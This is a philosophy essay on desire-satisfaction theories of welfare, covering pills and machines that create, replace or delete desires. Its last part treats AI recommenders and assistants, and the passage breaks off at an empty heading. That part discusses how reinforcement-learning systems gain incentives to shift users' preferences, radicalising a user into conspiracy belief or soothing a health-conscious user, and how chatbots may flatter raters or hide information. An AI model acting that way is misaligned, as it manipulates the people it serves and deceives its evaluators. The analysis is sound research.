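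Dorsey could answer that both acts serve desires you already have. You presumably want to enjoy your dinner, and you want to be able to pay the rent and think well of yourself. These existing desires give you a reason to order the Burmese food or study engineering, even if the new desires give you none.

Yu's other example is more difficult for Dorsey. A man strongly wants to be taller but can't change his height. If he came to want to be exactly as tall as he is, he would have a satisfied desire instead of a frustrated one. He plausibly has a reason to make this change. He probably also wants to stop minding about his height, in which case Dorsey can appeal to that desire. But if he doesn't, Dorsey has to say that the man has no prudential reason to change, even though he would be much better off and can't get what he wants now. This is less troubling for anyone who doubts that acquiring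 a satisfied desire is a benefit, but Dorsey's account is supposed to work even if it is.

### Faith's other desires

Yu's own solution is to deny that Faith's welfare would be the same either way. The case includes only one of her current desires, but a realistic Faith would have others. She probably wants to keep the desires that are central to her identity, as a lifelong Red Sox fan wants to go on being a fan. She may want to avoid having her psychology changed artificially, or she may want a meaningful life, which on a view Yu accepts includes setting goals, working towards them and achieving them.

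Suppose she has just one of these hidden desires, to keep wanting to be an astronaut, at strength 3. If she becomes an astronaut, her welfare is 5 + 3 = 8. If she takes the pill, she satisfies the new desire but frustrates the hidden one, so her welfare is 5 − 3 = 2. She should therefore take the tests, and Yu can still say that prudence consists in maximising welfare.

Yu argues that the tie would not be restored if the pill also gave Faith a counter-desire of strength 3 to be rid of her old ambition, because the total for the pill would be 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than 8. The counter-desire would need a strength of 6 to restore the tie. Yu accepts that Faith should then be prudentially neutral, but suggests that she may still have a reason of self-respect to take the tests.

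This reply assumes that the hidden desire survives the pill. But in Yu's version of the case, the pill removes Faith's desire to be an astronaut, and it could also remove her desire to keep that desire. If neither desire remains to be frustrated, the pill gives her 5 + 3 = 8, and a counter-desire of strength 3 is enough for a tie. Yu could say that the hidden desire counts as frustrated even after Faith has lost it, but defenders of the overlap requirement can't agree.

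Yu would presumably accept the tie in this version too. He compares Faith to a small child who wants chocolate ice cream, but who could instead come to want vanilla just as strongly and get that. If the child has no other relevant desires, it doesn't matter which flavor she gets. Yu thinks a Faith with no hidden desires would be in the same position, and that we resist this only because it is hard to imagine someone who has worked for years to become an astronaut and wouldn't mind losing the ambition.

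This seems right about much of the intuition. If Faith regarded her ambition as the child regards chocolate, it would be less clear that she should prefer the tests. It is harder to accept that taking a pill could be prudent just because the pill would produce a strong enough desire. Suppose the pill would give Faith a desire of strength 12 to be a pilot and remove every desire that might count against taking it. She would then get 12 from the pill and 8 from the tests, so on Yu's account she ought to take the pill, however much she dreads the change now.

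## Creating, replacing and removing desires to raise satisfaction

Yu and Dorsey disagree about whether Faith could have reason to take the pill, but both assume that satisfying the desire it creates would add to her welfare. If that assumption is wrong, Faith gains nothing from the pill that she could weigh against becoming an astronaut.

### Making desires satisfied and making satisfied desires

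John Rawls objected in 1982 that if satisfaction is all that matters, people must be ready to give up their attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more of it. In *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), Brian Barry replied that this misreads the idea. He thought the good lies in satisfying the wants a person actually has, which doesn't imply that she should have as many satisfied wants as possible. He adapted a slogan from population ethics, where some philosophers favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Barry's version favours satisfying the desires people have but is neutral about creating new desires that will be satisfied.

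Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, distinguishes two kinds of desire satisfactionism. On the *proactive* view, a person benefits from acquiring new satisfied desires, while on the *reactive* view, she benefits only from having her existing desires satisfied. Heathwood's theory is proactive because it ranks lives by their balance of satisfaction over frustration, and a new satisfied desire improves that balance.

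The proactive view fits many ordinary kindnesses. In Heathwood's example, you introduce a friend to a hobby she comes to love, which seems good for her even though she had no desire for it before. Dietz adds that a newborn baby, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover may have no significant desires about the distant future, but each would lose a great deal by dying. Most of what they would lose is the satisfaction of desires they don't have yet, which the reactive view doesn't count. He also points out that giving someone a desire that will be frustrated seems to harm her. If so, it is unclear why giving her one that will be satisfied can't benefit her.

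The best-known case for the reactive view is Parfit's addictive drug, which gives you a strong desire every morning and then satisfies it. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, describes a case without addiction, in which we paint the tree closest to Sydney Opera House red and then give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. It is hard to believe we have done her a favour. Dietz suggests that producing satisfaction this way can seem like cheating, much as it would be cheating to make your beliefs true by changing the world to match them.

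However, these cases don't isolate the creation of a desire very well. The friend who takes up a hobby probably already wanted to enjoy her weekends, so a reactive theorist can say that the hobby serves that desire. Parfit's addict may have only a behavioural desire for the drug, without finding it appealing, and on Heathwood's view satisfying that kind of desire doesn't benefit anyone. Even if Kate had wanted since childhood for the tree to be red, painting it would do very little for her, especially if she lived in Norway and never heard about it. So some of our reluctance to call the pill a favour must come from the pointlessness of what she wants.

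A better comparison keeps the object of the desire the same. Suppose a woman walks past a copper beech every day without noticing it. In one case, a friend teaches her to look at trees and she comes to love this one. In another, somebody puts a pill in her tea that makes her love the tree just as much. Most people will think that the friend benefited her, and will feel less sure about the pill. But both created a satisfied desire. If they affected her welfare differently, the difference must lie in how the desire arose, which is not part of the reactive view.

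Dietz also thinks the reactive view better fits the subjective spirit of desire theories. He says that on the proactive view, satisfied desires are good to acquire whether or not one wants to, just as knowledge is on an objective-list theory.

But the charge would also apply to the reactive view, which implies that it is good for a person to get what she already wants, even if she has no further desire to have her desires satisfied. The two views differ over whether having more satisfied desires is better, and someone can think it is without believing in an objective list.

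### The hypnotised book buyer

The reactive view is also surprisingly hard to state. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the medieval French epic. Even if the hypnosis did nothing for her, she now wants the book, and it seems that getting it would benefit her. Dietz calls this principle *Post-Acquisition Benefit*: if someone has already acquired a desire for $p$, then $p$ benefits her. (Read strictly, this would cover the buyer of the haircutting machine, who acquired a desire and then lost it, so a defender of the overlap requirement should add that she must still have the desire.)

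Now suppose a bystander knows that the hypnosis will happen tomorrow and can't prevent it. He orders the book today so that she has it when she wants it. He too seems to benefit her. Dietz calls this *Bystander Benefit*. He thinks both principles should appeal even to someone with reactive sympathies, because in each case the desire will exist anyway.

To see the difficulty, let $A$ be the woman's welfare if nobody hypnotises her and she gets no book, $B$ her welfare if she is hypnotised and gets it, and $C$ her welfare if she is hypnotised and doesn't. Post-Acquisition Benefit implies that the book makes her better off once she wants it. The reactive view implies that the hypnotist who supplies both the desire and the book doesn't make her better off than she would have been if he had left her alone:

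$$B > C \quad \text{and} \quad B \le A$$

If nothing else in her life is affected, $A$ is zero, since she has no desire about the book. So $B$, the value of a satisfied desire, can't be positive, and $C$, the value of a frustrated one, must be negative. Anyone who wants to avoid this result while keeping both claims has to let the value of a satisfied desire depend on which life is actual, when we judge it, or who judges it.

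### Five ways to state the reactive view

Fehige accepts the result. According to his *antifrustrationism*, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. Peter Singer compares this to a ledger in which creating a desire enters a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit. The hypnotist who creates the desire and then supplies the book leaves the woman as well off as she was before. But once she has the desire, getting the book makes her better off than going without it, because it saves her from frustration.

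Antifrustrationism is elegant but extremely pessimistic. A life in which a person got everything she ever wanted would be no better for her than never having existed, and a single frustrated desire would make it worse. A chapter on minimalist views of wellbeing from the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that antifrustrationists can still regard an early death as bad, for instance because it ruins a person's projects. That explains why death is bad for a novelist halfway through her book, but not why it is bad for a newborn baby, who has no projects to ruin. The view also implies that removing a desire is as good as satisfying it, so a pill that removed all of a person's desires would leave her as well off as anyone could be.

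A second approach is to judge every possible life by the desires the person *actually* has. If the hypnotist creates the desire and supplies the book, the woman gets what she actually wants. But she would also have got it if he had given her the book without hypnotising her, so the hypnosis itself did not benefit her. The view also implies, implausibly, that he would have benefited her by giving her a book she wouldn't have wanted. Eden Lin points out that on this view someone could even have been well off in a life where all her desires were frustrated, as long as that life contained the things she actually wants.

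Ignoring future desires doesn't help. A person who will need money in old age benefits from saving it now, even if she doesn't care yet, and the bystander benefits the woman by ordering the book today. Ignoring future desires also implies that the claim "owning the book would improve the woman's life" is false before the hypnosis and true a week later, which is odd because the events in her life are the same whenever we ask. Appealing to the desires she would have if fully informed doesn't help either, since a hypnotised woman might still want the book however much she learned.

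Dietz's best candidate is *Choice-relative Desire Satisfactionism*, on which a desire fails to count only from the standpoint of someone whose present choice determines whether it will exist. When the hypnotist is deciding what to do, the desire for the book doesn't count from his standpoint, so he can't claim to benefit the woman by creating and satisfying it. It does count from the standpoint of the bystander, who has no control over it, and from the hypnotist's own standpoint next week, when the desire exists whatever he then does.

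This gives the right answers about who should buy the book, but it makes how well off the woman is now depend on who is judging. A parent with much influence over a child's desires would have to ignore many that a neighbour should count. Worse, the bystander should think that the hypnotist did the woman good, because the bystander should count her satisfied desire as an extra benefit. The woman should think so too, if she had no control over the hypnosis. She would then be right to insist that the hypnotist was benefiting her, even though he would be right to deny it. Dietz calls this a weird kind of paternalism, and it is hard to see why anyone attracted to the reactive view would accept it.

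The fifth approach keeps the account of welfare unchanged and makes a claim about reasons, as Dorsey does in Faith's case. Dietz discusses another of Dorsey's examples, adapted from Richard Arneson, about a man who can either pursue his Olympic ambitions with mixed success or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey grants that the pill would give the man a higher welfare score, but thinks taking it would be a "terrible tragedy". Dietz replies that anyone who finds it a tragedy presumably thinks it would make the man worse off, so the example doesn't show that he has reason to choose a lower level of welfare. Dietz seems right about what most people have in mind, though Dorsey could say that by "worse" they don't mean a lower welfare score.

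Dietz thinks someone who gives up the reactive view can still say that the man has reason to be true to himself and that other people have reason to respect his autonomy. These reasons have nothing to do with how well off he is, so a large enough gain in satisfaction would outweigh them.

### Replacing a person's attachments

The shuffleboard pill replaces an ambition that was going badly, but *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a pill for someone whose life is going well. Arneson loves his spouse Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would make him lose interest in all of them and spend his days reading about science. He would be even more satisfied, with no false beliefs or regrets. If satisfaction is what makes a life good, he would be better off taking the pill, however much he hates the idea.

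The essay rejects this verdict because, it argues, we should respect the attitudes a person has, or would have had anyway, and shouldn't let attitudes we create outweigh them. If Arneson refuses the pill, his enthusiasm for full-time reading will never exist, so refusing neglects nobody's wishes. A young man who won't save for retirement is different, because his older self will exist and want the money. The essay proposes *preference-affecting* views, which apply the rules of person-affecting views in population ethics to individual preferences. One such view counts only the preferences that will exist whatever we choose.

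Whether this protects Sam depends on how we count desires. If Arneson's love for Sam next year is the same attitude as his love for Sam today, it already exists, and we can count the years of satisfaction he would lose by taking the pill. But Heathwood treats desires as existing at instants or over very short intervals. Next year's love is then a separate desire that Arneson will have only if he refuses the pill. That love depends on his choice as much as the love of reading does, so a view that ignores choice-dependent desires must ignore both. We would be left with something like Arneson's verdict on a friend who swallowed such a pill by accident, that we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

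A preference-affecting view that ignored every choice-dependent desire would also have the unwelcome implication that a hypnotist who makes a woman want a book and then never sends it does not harm her by creating the desire, because the desire would not have existed otherwise. Counting created frustrations but not created satisfactions avoids this, but it brings back the asymmetry that made antifrustrationism so bleak. The essay also mentions a compromise on which new satisfactions count but must exceed the losses by some threshold. This would let Arneson refuse a slightly better life without implying that no improvement could be large enough. According to the essay, this still imposes too much on him.

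### The desire machine

Arneson's pill gives him one new passion. *The Desire Machine* extends the idea to a machine that makes a person want everything that actually happens. The case is modelled on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates whatever experiences one likes and is a standard objection to hedonism. Someone who leaves the desire machine lives in the real world and actually gets everything she wants, but she loses any motivation to change anything and slides into lethargy. The overlap requirement does not rule out this case, since her desires overlap perfectly with their objects.

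The paper reaches the machine by a series of fairly innocent steps. If we judge a change of desires by the desires a person had before it, almost every change looks like a mistake, including giving up what she wanted as a child. If we judge it by the desires she has afterwards, wanting something easy to get, such as taking up woodworking, looks better than wanting something hard, such as going to Mars. But the easiest desires to satisfy are those for things that have already happened, so it would be best to want whatever is the case.

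Not everyone finds this conclusion absurd. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised his students to wish for things to happen as they do happen. But he expected them to learn this through reflection and to keep doing their duties, whereas the machine works by surgery and leaves a person with nothing to do. Heathwood could also say that we are repelled by her loss of dignity, which is separate from her welfare. That may explain part of our reaction, but according to the paper, entering the machine would clearly be bad *for her*.

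One remedy is to require that new desires cohere with the old ones. Some plausible rules of coherence are that one shouldn't want both $p$ and not-$p$, that one should want the means to one's ends, and that one shouldn't want something while also wanting not to want it. On this proposal, a rational change starts from the desires a person has and makes them fit together better. Coming to want everything that happens would depart much too far from those desires to count as rational.

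The paper raises three objections to this. When people make their beliefs more coherent, observation keeps supplying new information about the world, but it is unclear what plays that role for desires. Dorsey has suggested judgements about how good a life is, based on living it, but each person has lived only one life, and someone who left the machine would judge hers excellent. Coherence is also a poor guide to which changes are good. A person with no desires is perfectly coherent, and so was Stalin when he formed the desire to send his enemies to Siberia. An adult's desires, meanwhile, are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five.

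A defender could answer the last point by saying that she got from five to forty in small steps, each of which made sense at the time. That is probably true, but a slower machine could work in small steps too. If it taught her to like her commute this month and her damp flat the next, she might end up wanting everything without making an incoherent leap.

The paper's remaining objection is that coherence shows at most that she shouldn't enter the machine, not that she would be worse off inside. If more of her desires would be satisfied there, a desire satisfactionist has to say that she would be better off. The objection assumes that people should always do what is best for them, which Dorsey denies. But it still shows that coherence can't help anyone who thinks the machine would make her life worse.

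### Weighting desires by how fitting they are

The other remedy in *The Desire Machine* starts from the idea that desires, like fears and beliefs, can be right or wrong about their objects. It is fitting to fear something only if it is dangerous. Similarly, the author argues, a desire represents its object as good, so it is fitting to the extent that the object is desirable. Satisfying a desire then benefits a person more the more fitting it is. If $S_i$ is the strength of her $i$-th satisfied desire and $f_i$ is how fitting it is, we can write the view like this:

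$$W = \sum_i f_i S_i$$

This gives plausible results in the earlier cases. The friend's hobby is presumably a fitting thing to love, while a daily injection and a red tree in Sydney are not. The machine makes a person want injustices and leaves her without any projects, so the author concludes that her total would fall.

But that conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone. The machine makes her want *everything* that happens, including the good things she already wanted and had. Suppose she enters with forty satisfied desires, each with strength 6 and a fittingness of 0.8, for a total of 192. She leaves with those and a vast number of new desires for trivial or terrible facts. If the new desires have even a tiny positive weight, her total goes up. A million of them with strength 6 and a fittingness of 0.001 would add 6,000. If they have no weight, her total stays at 192, and any frustrations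 that counted against her are gone.

So the machine is bad for her at first only if some unfitting satisfactions lower her welfare, for example if wanting an injustice makes her worse off when it happens. Otherwise the harm comes later, because she will no longer bother to bring about some good things. This would harm a young woman with decades ahead of her, but not someone who used the machine on the last afternoon of her life.

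The author admits that this remedy gives up pure subjectivism, the view that nothing outside a person's own attitudes makes it better for her to want one thing than another. If satisfactions must be weighted by the desirability of their objects, her desires can fail to meet a standard whether or not she accepts it. The standard can vary between individuals, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner. The view also still satisfies the resonance constraint, because nothing benefits her unless she wants it. But if two people want different things equally strongly and both get them, one may be much better off because she wanted something more worthwhile. People who like desire theories for letting each person decide what her own good consists in will regard this as a large concession.

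An appeal to fittingness also doesn't rule out replacing one desire with another. Learning about the world is at least as fitting to want as mountain biking. Fittingness gives Arneson no reason to refuse to swap Sam and his bicycle for equally desirable things that he wants more strongly.

### Where a desire comes from

The friend and the pill produce the same love of the same tree, but in different ways. Connie Rosati holds that what is good for someone must suit her. Hypnosis, brain surgery or religious indoctrination might make a woman care about all sorts of things, but in a passage that Dietz quotes, Rosati writes that we would then generally say that "she has been made to fit them". One could therefore exclude desires that came about in the wrong way.

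Adaptive preferences are another common target. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, who named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the story, distinguished this kind of unnoticed adjustment from deliberately shaping one's own desires. The man who can't grow taller and works at coming to like his height is shaping his desires deliberately. A woman who has stopped wanting an education because girls in her village never get one may have adjusted hers without noticing.

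Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He thinks whether such a preference is worth pursuing depends on how the person herself appraises it. This seems a better test than Elster's contrast. A violinist who injures her hand may drift into teaching and come to love it without deciding to. If she thinks about how this happened and is glad of it, it would be odd to discount her satisfaction because she hadn't planned the change.

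Ordinary upbringing is the hardest case for any restriction on the origins of desires. Parents who start a girl on the violin at four are creating desires in her without giving her arguments. Nearly everyone acquires their tastes in food, their sense of what counts as a respectable job, and their religion or lack of one in much the same way. If a desire counts only when the person formed it deliberately, very few desires will count. If it must suit a character she already has, the test works for an adult under hypnosis but is hard to apply to a baby, whose character is still forming. Rosati could appeal to the child's temperament and talents, and say that lessons suit a musical child better than a bored one. That helps with the violin, but it is hard to tell from a newborn's temperament and talents which religion would suit her.

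Most desires formed by upbringing pass the test of later appraisal, because most adults are content with much of what they learned to care about. But desires produced by skilled hypnosis pass too, because a hypnotist who can make a woman want a book can also make her approve of wanting it. He could also make her go on approving after she learns where the desire came from, so requiring that wouldn't solve the problem. If we require that the approval itself not come from hypnosis, we bring back the restriction on origins that the test was supposed to replace.

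Dietz has two more general objections. First, once the woman wants *The Song of Roland*, owning it seems to benefit her however she came to want it, so it is wrong to give the desire no weight. Second, restricting desires by their origins doesn't yield the reactive view, since it still implies that acquiring more satisfied desires of the approved kind is good for her. The second objection won't trouble someone who only wants to distinguish the friend from the pill. The first is more serious, especially for adaptive preferences. If the woman in the village has come to want a sewing machine instead of an education, discounting that desire would mean that giving her the machine does her less good.

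The proactive view explains differently what is wrong with her situation. If satisfying her few modest desires is worth 10 in total, but with schooling she would form and satisfy other desires worth 50, a proactive theorist can say that schooling would benefit her by 40, even though she doesn't want it now. The theorist can also accept that the sewing machine is good for her. It is much harder to say that schooling would benefit her on the reactive view. But the proactive explanation fails if she has adapted so thoroughly that she wants her present life very strongly, and Heathwood has to say that such a woman is doing very well.

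### Deleting desires

A less ambitious intervention removes a desire without replacing it. Such interventions usually come up in discussions of preference utilitarianism, the view that acts are right if they maximise the overall satisfaction of preferences. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that this view leaves open whether we should change the world to fit people's preferences or change their preferences to fit the world. For example, we could give a starving man food or make him want to die.

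Nobody recommends the second, but Zinke thinks that changing preferences is sometimes right. In one example, a teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons will not improve. In another, a couple want to spend their honeymoon together, but he wants the sea, she wants the mountains, and they can afford only one trip. These desires cannot all be satisfied as things stand, so Zinke thinks a utilitarian should try to change what somebody wants.

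Both judgements depend a good deal on how the preference is removed. Zinke imagines the parents encouraging their daughter to paint or play sport, or introducing her to punk, where her voice might matter less. Few people would object to that, but far more would object if the parents crushed a pill into her breakfast and she forgot that she had ever wanted to sing. Similarly, the bride may show her husband photographs of the Alps, but she may not drug him. In each case both methods remove the same preference, so a utilitarian has to explain the difference by something other than the effect on that preference.

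The arithmetic can also recommend deletion far too readily. Suppose the daughter's ambition has strength 6, and that it will be satisfied with probability $p$ and otherwise frustrated. Its expected value over any given period is

$$6p - 6(1-p) = 12p - 6$$

This is negative unless her chances are better than even, so the parents should delete almost any ambition that is more likely to fail than succeed. If they could replace it with a satisfied desire to paint, at strength 4, they should keep the original only if her chances were better than five in six. Very few aspiring musicians, novelists or Olympic athletes have odds like that. One could soften this by treating the years of trying as anticipation, which needn't count as frustration, or by adding the pleasure she takes in singing. But it would still be strange if parents had to work out such probabilities before deciding whether to let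 their daughter keep her dream.

The natural explanation of why the pill is wrong is that she doesn't want anyone to tamper with her ambition. If she has such a higher-order preference, deleting the ambition frustrates it. Zinke answers that we can delete the higher-order preference first. If there are further preferences above it, we can start from the top or remove them all at once. Deleting the ambition then frustrates no higher-order preference. Zinke allows for a self-referential preference, such as a wish that nobody interfere with this very wish, which can't be removed without being frustrated. But what the change makes possible could outweigh the loss of that one preference.

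This answer assumes that a preference no longer counts once it has gone. Defenders of the overlap requirement have to accept that assumption, but others can reject it. Suppose the daughter has wanted for 1,000 days, at strength 4, that nobody ever take away her ambition. On the time-of-desire view, a pill that removes both the ambition and this desire tomorrow frustrates the desire throughout those 1,000 days and lowers her welfare by 4,000, whichever it removes first. So whether Zinke's method avoids frustrating anyone depends on when a desire has to exist to count.

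Zinke herself thinks there are limits to changing preferences. She describes a *preference adjustment machine* that deletes every unsatisfied preference and then creates extremely strong preferences for whatever is the case. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the machine would make people strongly prefer that it did. Preference utilitarians seem obliged to plug everyone into the machine. To avoid this, Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. She doubts that preference utilitarians could justify this rule, because its appeal seems to come from valuing autonomy or personal identity, while preference utilitarians value only satisfaction.

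The rule also gets some cases wrong. A widow may wish every day that her husband were alive. This wish cannot be satisfied and makes her miserable, so under the rule we should remove it. But if a doctor did this without asking, many people would think he had taken something from her. A man who gave up smoking years ago may still have cravings that he could easily satisfy but would love to be rid of. Removing them would be a kindness, but under the rule we should give him a cigarette instead, unless his preference for not smoking takes priority. The two cases seem to differ in how the desire is connected to the rest of what the person cares about, because the widow's wish is part of loving her husband, while the smoker regards his cravings as a nuisance.

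A preference utilitarian can explain some of this. The smoker wants to lose his craving, and the widow probably wants to go on missing her husband, so deleting the desire satisfies a preference in his case and frustrates one in hers. There are also practical reasons for caution. Doctors make mistakes about what people want, and patients who feared secret treatments would stop trusting their doctors. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* accepts that such indirect reasons matter but denies that they account for everything, since we can stipulate that nobody will find out and that the treatment will work. One could then add a rule against changing people's desires without their consent. The essay calls such a rule puzzling if the change really would be better for them, because it would forbid us to do them good.

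If the doctor removes the widow's grief together with her wish to keep it, and her life afterwards contains more satisfaction, a preference utilitarian who ignores lost desires can't say that the doctor has made her worse off. A preference utilitarian who counts lost desires can say so, provided she wanted to go on missing her husband whatever she might later feel. But if Ellie had wanted at sixteen never to stop liking rock, that lost desire would also count against her change of taste at fifty.

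## AI systems that change the preferences they serve

Many people spend hours a day with software that responds to what they like and may also change it. A recommender system chooses the posts or videos in someone's feed, and a chatbot adapts its answers to the person typing. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant may soothe her worries about her health instead of continually urging her to eat well, because soothing her raises that satisfaction more. She then ends up contentedly eating fast food.

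An AI system can learn to change its users' preferences without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training then makes actions more likely if they led to a higher total reward. If the reward tracks how satisfied the user is, the system can raise the total either by supplying more of what she wants or by shifting her wants towards things that are easy to supply, and the total doesn't show which it did.

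### News and clips

Suppose a feed can fill each of a user's days with either news or short clips. One day of clips changes how much she values each kind of content, and the change lasts.

| | A day of news | A day of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Before any clips | 5 | 1 |
| After one day of clips | 1 | 8 |

Three days of news give her 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, and her preferences never change. Three days of clips give her 1 + 8 + 8 = 17, measured by the preference she has on each day. A system that maximises the sum of her daily satisfaction over three days will therefore show her clips, although she starts out valuing news five times as much. Clips give her 4 less than news on the first day and 3 more on each later day. Over two days, clips give 9 and news gives 10, but over thirty days clips give 233 and news gives 150.

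The figure of 17 comes from judging each day by the preference she has that day, in line with the overlap requirement. Judged by the preferences she had at the start, three days of clips are worth only 3. People who think we should go by a person's present preferences when choosing for her will use the figure of 3. So will many who sympathise with the reactive view, because tastes the system creates add nothing to that figure.

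By the preferences the user ends up with, the clips are worth 24, and three days of news would have been worth 3. This comparison applies the rule that one should do whatever the person will turn out to prefer, which has the same defect here as in Deborah's case, because either choice produces someone who approves of it. If the system had shown news, the user would have gone on preferring news, by 15 to 3.

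Pettigrew's rule lies in between, giving weight $\alpha$ to her last preferences and the rest to her first ones. Clips are then worth 3 + 21$\alpha$ and news is worth 15, so the system should show clips if $\alpha$ is above four-sevenths.

The total of 17 adds a 1 from before the change to two 8s from after it, which assumes that a unit of value means the same at both times. Pettigrew's mixture also needs this assumption, but the totals of 3 and 24 don't, because each uses a single set of preferences. If each unit of her later enthusiasm were worth half as much, the clips would total 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 and news would win. We could also rescale her preferences, in the spirit of Voorhoeve's scale, so that whichever option she likes better always counts as 1 and the other as 0. News would then total 3 and clips 2, and clips would total less than news however long she watched.

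A real recommender can have an incentive to change a user's preferences even if nobody can justify comparing her later enthusiasm for clips with her earlier interest in the news. Its reward is usually something like clicks or minutes watched, which are counted the same way before and after the change. If clips bring in more minutes, training favours recommending them.

### A model in which the reward function can change

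Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues introduced a version for people whose preferences change, the dynamic reward Markov decision process:

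$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of what they call the user's cognitive states. $R_\theta$ represents how she would evaluate each step in cognitive state $\theta$. The important change is in $T$, which gives the probability of the next state of the world *and* the user's next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action. So an action can change the standard by which she judges it. The news and clips example has one state of the world, two cognitive states and two actions.

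A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every reward function the user could come to have. Somebody then has to decide which reward functions count. Adding the user's cognitive state to the description of the world doesn't avoid this decision, because we would still have to say which cognitive state to evaluate each step by.

In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing them to him has a value of −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at 100. His total satisfaction is therefore positive from the third step on, which favors influencing him. Most people will think that the conspiracy theorist's approval shouldn't count. But if we keep the numbers and replace the conspiracy theories with opera, the same influence looks like an education.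 Carroll and colleagues infer that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to determine which notion of alignment is right for it.

They also prove that the incentive is fairly general. Their theorem covers cases with a finite number of states, two reward functions and a change that the system can cause but not undo. Suppose some policy has a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy could have without it. Then, if the system looks far enough ahead, every policy that maximises the user's satisfaction at each step will cause the change. The theorem applies to the news and clips example because the long-run average is 8 after the change and 5 without it. If her favourite always counts as 1, both averages are 1 and the theorem doesn't apply.

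Making a system short-sighted removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. Clickbait, for example, gives a user more satisfaction today but makes her distrust the recommendations tomorrow. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will show it, whereas a system with a longer horizon will account for the lost trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

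Carroll and colleagues informally define a reward function in this model as whatever the best current technique would learn about how the person now evaluates things. Such techniques pick up beliefs, moods, biases and hunger as well as desires. Someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another might count as having a new reward function, though she wants nothing new for its own sake. So a desire satisfactionist can use the model only if she assumes that the reward function reflects intrinsic desires, which is a big assumption when it is inferred from clicks.

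### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring what a system does. *Real-time Reward* scores each step by the reward function the user has at that step. They think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to using this rule, because a click reflects the user's preferences when she clicks. The rule seems to respect the user as she is at each moment, but a system that follows it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

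*Final Reward* judges every step by the reward function the user has at the end. This may be attractive because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But the user's earlier preferences are then ignored, so the system has an incentive to turn her into someone who is easy to please. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to how developers commonly train chatbots, where people compare finished answers and developers reward the model for giving the kind those people prefer. The model can win such comparisons by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

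*Initial Reward* evaluates every step with the reward function the user starts with. The system can still have reason to influence her, even though changing her mind doesn't change that function. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to bring him back if he drifts away. The rule can also move people away from the preferences it is supposed to respect. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. Under Initial Reward, the system should make him a poet and keep him one, even though each step would then be worth −10 to him. The recommendation would be the same however negative that number was.

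*Natural Shifts Reward* scores each step by the preferences the user would have had at that time if the system had done nothing. This allows for preferences that change as she grows up, but not for helping them improve more than they would have anyway. The system would also still make Derek a poet, because without it he would have gone on wanting to be one.

*Constrained RT (real-time) Reward* allows only policies under which the user's preferences develop just as they would have without the system. Among these, it picks the one that satisfies her most at each step. Because it rules out all influence, a tutoring program that followed it could never get a pupil interested in history, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy left is to do nothing.

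*Myopic Reward* considers only the next step, so it recommends clickbait. It also makes a system worse at any task that requires planning.

*Privileged Reward* uses a single reward function that somebody has identified as correct, such as what the user would want if she knew more and thought faster. The results are fine if the right function is chosen, but the rule doesn't help anyone choose it. It also doesn't ensure that the person keeps the privileged preferences. For example, satisfying Derek's ambition makes him lose it even if that ambition is privileged.

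The last rule, *ParetoUD*, requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning at least as good as inaction by every reward function the user could come to have. The policy must also be Pareto efficient among those that pass this test, so that no other passing policy is better by one reward function without being worse by another. This allows influence if all the user's possible selves would welcome it. But when they disagree sharply, as in Bob's case, only inaction passes.

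Suppose the user of the feed would have kept her original preferences if the system had done nothing. Then the eight rules give these results:

| Rule | Three days of news | Three days of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time Reward | 15 | 17 |
| Final Reward | 15 | 24 |
| Initial Reward | 15 | 3 |
| Natural Shifts Reward | 15 | 3 |
| Constrained RT Reward | 15 | Not allowed |
| Myopic Reward (first day only) | 5 | 1 |
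| Privileged Reward, original preferences | 15 | 3 |
| Privileged Reward, later preferences | 3 | 24 |
| ParetoUD | Allowed | Depends on what inaction is worth |

The result for ParetoUD depends on what she would have done without the feed. If she would have read the same news in a newspaper, inaction is worth 15 by her original preferences and clips are worth 3, so clips fail. If she would have had neither news nor clips, and values that at 0, then news is better than inaction by both sets of preferences (15 and 3), and so are clips (3 and 24). Neither option beats the other by both sets, so both are Pareto efficient. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues criticise for being too cautious, would then allow the system to turn her into someone who hardly cares about news. The (better than inaction) test is easier for a system to pass when the people it serves have worse alternatives.

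### Changing tastes or discovering them

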